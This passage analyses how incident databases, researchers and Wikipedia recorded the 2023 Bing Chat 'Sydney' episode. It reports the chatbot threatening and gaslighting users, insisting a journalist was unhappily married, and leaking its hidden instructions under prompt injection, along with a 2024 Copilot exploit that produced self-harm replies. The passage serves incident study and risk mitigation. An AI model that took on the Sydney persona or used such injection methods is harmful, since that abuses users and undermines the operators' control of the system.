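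The most important omission is a complaint made nearly eleven weeks before the launch. On 23 November 2022, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, reports that the chatbot "became rude" after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta mentioned possibly reporting it, it replied, "No one will listen to you or believe you." *Fortune* could not confirm that the replies were authentic. Microsoft did not comment on them but confirmed that it had begun testing a chat feature code-named Sydney, based on earlier models, in India in late 2020.

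If Gupta's account is accurate, Microsoft had a written warning on its own website before the launch. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but a member of the public had apparently already discovered this one. Sean McGregor founded the database so that companies could learn from earlier failures like the one Gupta reported.

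### Chatbots as improvising actors

The records do not cover why Bing Chat behaved as it did. McGregor tried to explain it in his post on improv, published on the database's blog on 28 March 2023. Two days later, in *Why ChatBots Go Rogue and AI Risk Checklists*, he told the database's mailing list that he was responding to "much alarmism about the apparent intent of chatbots" (McGregor, 2023).

McGregor argues that a chatbot responds to text as improvising actors respond to each other under the "Yes, and" rule, by accepting the premise it is given and adding to it. Microsoft provides the opening premise in hidden instructions, and the user provides the rest without seeing them. If the instructions had described Sydney as a one-armed German astronaut, the model would have drawn on what it had learned about astronauts, Germans and people with one arm.

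Later text can outweigh instructions, so they are not rules in the ordinary sense. McGregor demonstrated this on ChatGPT. He told it never to reply with the phrase "two bits", and it agreed. He then typed "Shave and a haircut...", the first half of an old musical joke, and it replied with "two bits".

McGregor's main example is the passage in which Roose asked about a "shadow self". McGregor reads the question as a request to combine dark personality traits with being a chatbot. The hidden instructions steered the chatbot towards positive replies, but Roose's messages steered it towards dark ones, and dark material made up more of the conversation as it went on. McGregor writes that Microsoft created Sydney and Roose "made it Sydney noir". He calls the word "your" in "your shadow self" misleading, because there was no Sydney apart from the instructions and the messages.

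He explains the deleted messages in a similar way. A separate safety program seems to have replaced them with refusals. If those refusals became part of the conversation, the model would have continued as a character who had just refused, until further messages from Roose made the refusal less prominent.

The transcript supports this reading in more detail than McGregor gives. Much of the "I want to be alive" speech that alarmed readers was already in the conversation in some form. One hidden instruction was that Sydney does not include images, because the chat box cannot display them. When Roose asked what new ability it would like, Sydney mentioned that limit and chose seeing images and videos. Asked about its shadow self, it first answered "I'm just a chat mode", then suggested that the shadow might be the part that wanted to see images or change its rules. Roose repeated both suggestions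 and told it to be as unfiltered as possible. The speech that followed includes both wishes. It also complains about being "stuck in this chatbox", which echoes an instruction that Sydney's action "is limited to the chatbox".

The declarations of love are harder to explain this way. McGregor says only that such conversations are common online and that the earlier messages had primed the chatbot for one. Roose had primed it to some extent by asking if they could be friends, writing "i trust you and i like you!" and inviting it to tell him a secret. But he then offered several new premises, including a happy marriage, films and programming languages, which an actor following "Yes, and" would have accepted. The chatbot replied, "Actually, you're not happily married", and turned the programming question into another declaration. It had also refused to accept a cinema-goer's premise that the year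 was 2023.

A tendency by Bing Chat to copy its own earlier messages would explain this better. For most of the second hour, it ended almost every reply with the same questions: "Do you believe me? Do you trust me? Do you like me?"

McGregor's account of text prediction is also too simple. He writes that the chatbot "will always select the most likely next output" consistent with its training text. Chatbots usually choose at random among several likely continuations, which is why the same question can produce different answers. Developers also train chatbots further after they learn to predict web text, so their replies need not resemble posts on an internet forum. McGregor's account covers "all modern chatbots", so it doesn't explain why Bing Chat misbehaved and ChatGPT mostly did not.

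He claims that the hidden rules, the earlier messages or the statistics of human speech online can explain every reply in the transcript. He is probably right, but the same three things could explain the replies in almost any transcript.

### Training, haste and search results

The rival explanations start from the contrast between Bing Chat and ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with human feedback, by having people talk to it and pick the best responses. Willison suspected that Microsoft had skipped this step and relied on written instructions instead. His evidence was the long list of rules, since a model that had learned how to behave would need them less.

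Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, developed this into a fuller theory in a comment that *AI #1* reproduces. He proposed that Bing Chat was an early GPT-4 model that Microsoft had quickly trained further on sample dialogues, without human feedback. Microsoft was racing to launch before Google, and OpenAI had little reason to share its most valuable data. Without training on human feedback, he argued, a model's errors accumulate over a conversation and it starts repeating itself, whereas ChatGPT tends to recover. This fits the second hour of Roose's transcript well. It would also explain why limiting the length of conversations helped, though Gwern called that "a crude hack".

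Gwern was right about GPT-4, but that does not show he was right about the training. He inferred that part from the chatbot's behaviour, the short schedule and the fact that Microsoft did not mention human feedback when describing its methods.

His last suggestion was that a user who asked about Sydney could cause Bing Chat to retrieve articles about Sydney's threats from the web and behave as they described. Many such articles were online by mid-February. Von Hagen's case fits this explanation, because the chatbot searched for his name and for "Bing Chat" before it called him a potential threat. Roose's may fit too, because early in the conversation the chatbot told him that hackers had used "a simple hack" to trick it into revealing its instructions, a detail he had not supplied.

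Gupta's complaint, from November 2022, conflicts with two parts of this theory. The press had not yet covered Sydney's threats, so the chatbot had no such coverage to retrieve. Search results may have amplified the behaviour later, but they cannot have started it. The rush to follow ChatGPT cannot have started it either, because ChatGPT was still a week from release, though haste could explain why Microsoft launched without fixing the problem. Weak training fits the earlier date best, although the model in India was different.

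The alignment researcher John Wentworth, also quoted in *AI #1*, questioned whether there was much to explain. He argued that a model can produce the sentence "I'm thinking about ways to kill you" without planning anything, and that most of the published examples were a dramatic show of misalignment that did little harm. If he is right, "exposure to toxic content" is a better category for record 503 than it first appears, because the harm came from reading the messages. Connor Leahy, who called Sydney "a warning shot" in *Time*, was more concerned with what a later system might do. Both views can be correct even if the chatbot did not mean what it wrote.

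### What an index can be expected to know

The editors can reasonably defend themselves against some of these criticisms, because they index published reports and do not investigate incidents. They list the developer, deployer and harmed parties as alleged, and link to the articles so that readers can judge for themselves. Nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI could have established the cause in early 2023, and choosing one theory would have been worse than giving none. According to the note about variants on each record's page, variants, "unlike other incidents", need no report from outside the database. This implies that an ordinary incident does need one, so Gupta's forum post may not have qualified until the press covered it in February 2023.

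It did qualify after that, and editors were still adding Bing Chat records in the following months. The defence also doesn't cover the blank deployer fields, Roose's absence or the death threats attributed to von Hagen. To correct those, editors needed only to compare each record with its own reports.

An automated record would not obviously have been better. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies news about AI incidents. The OECD's *Bing Chatbot Exposes Confidential Instructions After Prompt Injection Attack* (2023) has an AI-generated summary that names Kevin Liu and the code name Sydney, which Lam's description of the leak omits. But it also describes the chatbot as "powered by ChatGPT". Its explanation of why the event counts as an incident or hazard refers to an "incorrect answer and inappropriate responses",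 although Liu had obtained an accurate copy of Microsoft's instructions.

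## Who has used the records since?

At least two researchers have used the Bing Chat records in roughly the way Sean McGregor intended when he founded the AIID, as a guide to avoiding a repeat of earlier failures. Stanley and Lettie (2024) wrote *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* for government agencies and other organisations considering a public chatbot. The report is from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. They call the resulting guide LILAC, short for "List of Interventions for LLM-Assisted Chatbots" (an LLM is a large language model).

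### A checklist made from incidents

In June 2024 Stanley and Lettie searched the AIID for "chatbot" or "LLM" and found 135 incidents. They kept those in which a user had conversed with the system and its output had led to a bad outcome, or could have according to the reports. They dropped cases in which the chatbot's text played no part, such as breaches of account security. They sorted the remaining 52 incidents by theme into 10 categories of risk. Seven concern what a chatbot writes, including false information, toxic content and leaks. The other three concern chatbots that present themselves as people or partners, for instance by forming emotional bonds with users.

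Five of the 52 are records of Bing Chat in February 2023.

| Record | Event | Category and subcategory in LILAC | Outcome in LILAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 470 | Covid disinformation cited as fact | False information: self-perpetuating misinformation | Misinformed public |
| 473 | Leak of the hidden instructions | Leakage: company data | Access to sensitive company data |
| 477 | Long conversations, including Kevin Roose's | Toxic and disrespectful content: harasses users | Abuse and intimidation |
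| 503 | Threats to Marvin von Hagen and Seth Lazar | Toxic and disrespectful content: harasses users | Abuse and intimidation |
| 511 | Quarrel over film times | Toxic and disrespectful content: harasses users | Abuse and intimidation |

Stanley and Lettie saw the same fault in all of the last three events, a chatbot turning on the person it was talking to. "Harassment" describes this better than the titles in the AI Incident Database, which attribute incident 477 to hallucination and incident 511 to "date confusion". The better word helps most with 511, because a developer who read only its title would fix how the chatbot handles dates and miss how it treated the user.

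In a table of examples, Stanley and Lettie summarise incident 503 as "threatened one user, became obsessed with another". The second user is presumably Roose, whose conversation the database files under 477, though one of the articles attached to 503 also covers it. Khoa Lam's description of 503 does not mention an obsession, so Stanley and Lettie seem to have read beyond it. Their MITRE appendix nevertheless reproduces the database's descriptions without correcting them, including the mistakes of linking the death threats to von Hagen and the leaked instructions to ChatGPT.

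The harassment subcategory contains only these three records, which all concern one product in one week. If Lam had grouped them as variants of a single incident, the subcategory would contain one case. This matters little for a checklist, since a developer needs to know only that harassment can happen, but the three records are not evidence that chatbots often harassed people. The subcategory could also have included incident 456, in which users of Replika, a companion app, complained that its chatbots sexually harassed them, but Stanley and Lettie put that under emotional bonds instead.

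They explain in a footnote that, for most incidents that might affect users' wellbeing, reports "presume an impact but do not provide firm evidence for it", such as a quotation from somebody who felt harmed. They therefore describe the outcome of incident 503 as a "potential impact to user wellness". This description fits von Hagen, who did not feel in danger, better than it would fit Roose, who had trouble sleeping.

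They make an exception for incident 474, in which Replika's companions suddenly changed their behaviour towards paying users. As evidence of harm, they cite Laestadius and colleagues' analysis of Reddit posts. But that analysis is from 2022, and the database dates the change to February 2023, so it cannot be evidence of how the change affected people. The caveat therefore probably applies to incident 474 too.

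Two Bing Chat records, 468 on inaccurate answers and 504 on the launch demonstration, are not among the 52. Either the search missed them or they failed one of the criteria. The error in Google's advertisement for its chatbot, Bard, is included, and Stanley and Lettie single it out as a case where someone had measured reputational damage, an 8% fall in the share price. Dmitri Brereton's complaint about uneven attention to Google's and Microsoft's errors therefore applies to LILAC too.

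In the second half of the study, Stanley and Lettie collected 30 remedies and matched them to the 10 categories. Those for toxic content include limiting session length, as Microsoft did, and giving users a control to redirect the conversation. Their example of such a control is Bing's restart button. They warn that these controls help only users who recognise that something has gone wrong. Their reason for limiting sessions, that a long one may be a sign of misuse, differs from Microsoft's.

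The matches are suggestions, not test results. Stanley and Lettie linked a remedy to a risk if they found somebody using it against that risk or "could explain between ourselves" how it might help.

### Other research

Citations of the Bing Chat record numbers are otherwise hard to find. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, for example, uses both the episode and the AIID but does not link them. It opens with Roose's attempts to steer Bing Chat back to ordinary search. It examines how failures change as AI agents, systems that act towards a user's goals with some independence, do more between human decisions.

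Researchers combined the AI Incident Database (AIID) with a rival catalogue, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incident and Controversy repository (AIAAIC). They selected 695 out of 3,754 records and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure. They individually cite nine incidents from the AIID and 34 from AIAAIC. Both of their Bing Chat cases come from AIAAIC.

Wang and colleagues class the first case, which AIAAIC calls "Bing Chat recommends journalist divorce wife", as "insufficient control". Roose repeatedly tried and failed to change the subject, and Microsoft's eventual remedy was a limit on all users rather than something Roose could have used at the time. Wang and colleagues do note that he could have closed the window. They place the fault in what the user was able to do, while Stanley and Lettie place it in what the chatbot wrote. Both are reasonable readings of the transcript, and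 neither has much to do with hallucination.

The second case is the Associated Press reporter whom Bing Chat accused of involvement in a murder. None of the AIID's seven records covers it, but AIAAIC has an entry. Wang and colleagues use the case as an example of a failed intervention, because the chatbot became hostile and made more false accusations when the reporter asked it to explain its earlier errors. In LILAC, Stanley and Lettie's subcategory for false claims about people includes several defamation cases but none involving Bing Chat, because they drew their incidents from the AIID alone.

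Wang and colleagues tested how much the two catalogues overlap. Of 20 AIAAIC incidents and 16 AIID incidents with "agent" in the title, only six appeared in both. They also searched titles for "bot", but none of the AIID's seven Bing Chat titles contains it. They could have found those records only through their list of product names or a tag for agents. Some may be among the 695, or among the 29 duplicates they removed, but the citations do not show whether they are.

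Other researchers use the AIID's records in bulk. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes a way to match each newly submitted report to an incident already on file. The Bing Chat records would be an awkward test for this method, because Lam attached one *Washington Post* article to three different incidents. The AIID's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes a program that would score the severity of each harm in a record and give a confidence rating for its analysis. That rating could be useful for harms that reporters have only presumed.

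Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), including McGregor, use the AIID in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* to study chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it. They compare 2024 with 2025, so their study doesn't cover Bing Chat's first weeks. They warn that the number of incidents on file depends not only on how often a system does harm, but also on how many people use it and how much the press covers it, and this applies to Bing Chat too. The number of records also differs from the number of cases. Their search found 12 fully matching incidents for 2025, which they estimate represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, whereas Bing Chat's launch alone produced seven records.

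### Retelling the story

People who describe what happened, rather than count incidents, have mostly relied on press articles and users' own posts. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) has a passage on Bing Chat's "hostility, manipulation and threat-making". It covers the threat to von Hagen, the tale about spying through webcams, the declaration of love, and the chatbot's habit of calling users enemies and gaslighting them. The passage cites *Time*, *The Verge*, Roose's article, a piece by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger and a post by a user called Curious Evolver. It does not cite the AIID, although the database had stored the first three articles. "Manipulation" is an obvious heading for those three when they are read together, but the AIID had filed them under separate incidents (503, 468 and 477).

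In March 2026, Wikipedia's article *Sydney (Microsoft)* had 60 references, none of them to the AIID. Ten were tweets, six were Microsoft documents, and most of the rest were press articles. At least eight of the 60 are also reports in the AIID, including von Hagen's and Lazar's tweets, the Ars Technica article on the leak and Microsoft's notice of the five-turn limit. This overlap is not evidence that Wikipedia's editors drew on the AIID, because anyone researching the episode would find these documents first.

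The article's structure also suggests that it was written independently of the AIID. Wikipedia's editors arranged much of the episode by person, with headings for Kevin Liu, von Hagen, Lazar, Roose and others, whereas Lam arranged it by type of failure. They include the Associated Press reporter and Deepa Gupta's complaint of November 2022, both missing from the seven records. They also include a Reddit user, mirobin, who found that the chatbot "gets very hostile" when asked to look up articles about the leak, which Ars Technica then confirmed independently. They do not repeat the AIID's mistake about von Hagen and death threats.

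The article draws directly on its sources, but it has mistakes of its own, and one of the sources looks doubtful. It gives the eventual limit as 300 sessions a day, when Microsoft allowed 300 turns. Its short section on research mentions "a comprehensive analysis" of Sydney but includes no findings, and the work it cites is attributed to an "Antrhophic Research Lab".

In November 2024, Simon Willison published a timeline to accompany a public conversation with Benj Edwards, who had covered the launch for Ars Technica. Willison says he made a transcript of the video and used the chatbot Claude to pick out articles worth linking. The timeline's eight entries, dated 7 to 17 February 2023, are three articles by Edwards, a post by Willison, two tweets, Roose's article and a piece in *Futurism*. Willison adds Gupta's forum post separately and calls it "amazing". He does not link to the AIID, but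 he and Edwards had followed the events as they happened and needed an index less than most people.

Roose had even less need of the records, because he could draw on his own memory. *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, his retrospective from February 2024, begins with him recalling how he said good night to his wife and then had "the strangest first date of my life". He now worried that companies had overcorrected, since the complaint he heard most often was that chatbots were boring.

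*Sydney (Microsoft)* reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell cited Roose's conversation in written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, when he argued for stronger regulation of AI. The same article says that in August 2024 a Twitter user showed that Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, could imitate Sydney in a rant against Roose, who wrote later that month about his poor reputation with chatbots. The model had presumably learned the persona from online text about it. The AIID's pages may have been a tiny part of that text, but nobody has shown that they made any difference.

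### The OECD's separate entries

The OECD's automated incident monitor picked up the leaked instructions independently of the AIID. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it detects AI incidents in data from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. In the AIID, an editor groups the articles instead.

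Like the AIID, the OECD treats the leak as harm to a company, listing "Business" as the affected stakeholder and "Reputational" as the type of harm. But the explanation the OECD's program wrote for the same entry is about misinformation and "user frustration". Whether a researcher counted the harm as one to business or to users would therefore depend on whether they filtered the data by stakeholder or read the explanation.

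Automation also left it unclear where one event ends and another begins. In February 2024, after Microsoft had renamed Bing Chat as Copilot, users again published threatening replies from it, and some of them announced that Sydney was back. The OECD has two entries for this. *Microsoft Copilot AI Exploit Causes Threatening and Manipulative Responses* (2024), dated 26 February, concerns a godlike persona that demanded obedience. *Microsoft Copilot AI Issues Harmful and Suicidal Responses to Users* (2024), dated 1 March, concerns replies that suggested self-harm and dismissed a user's post-traumatic stress disorder. Both entries mention users with that condition and include Microsoft's response.

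The entries differ over the cause. According to the first, someone "maliciously manipulated" Copilot with a crafted prompt. The second gives Microsoft's explanation, which also blamed manipulated prompts, but adds that users had received harmful replies in ordinary use. It then states that the system's use "led directly to psychological harm", a stronger claim than Stanley and Lettie thought most such reports could support.
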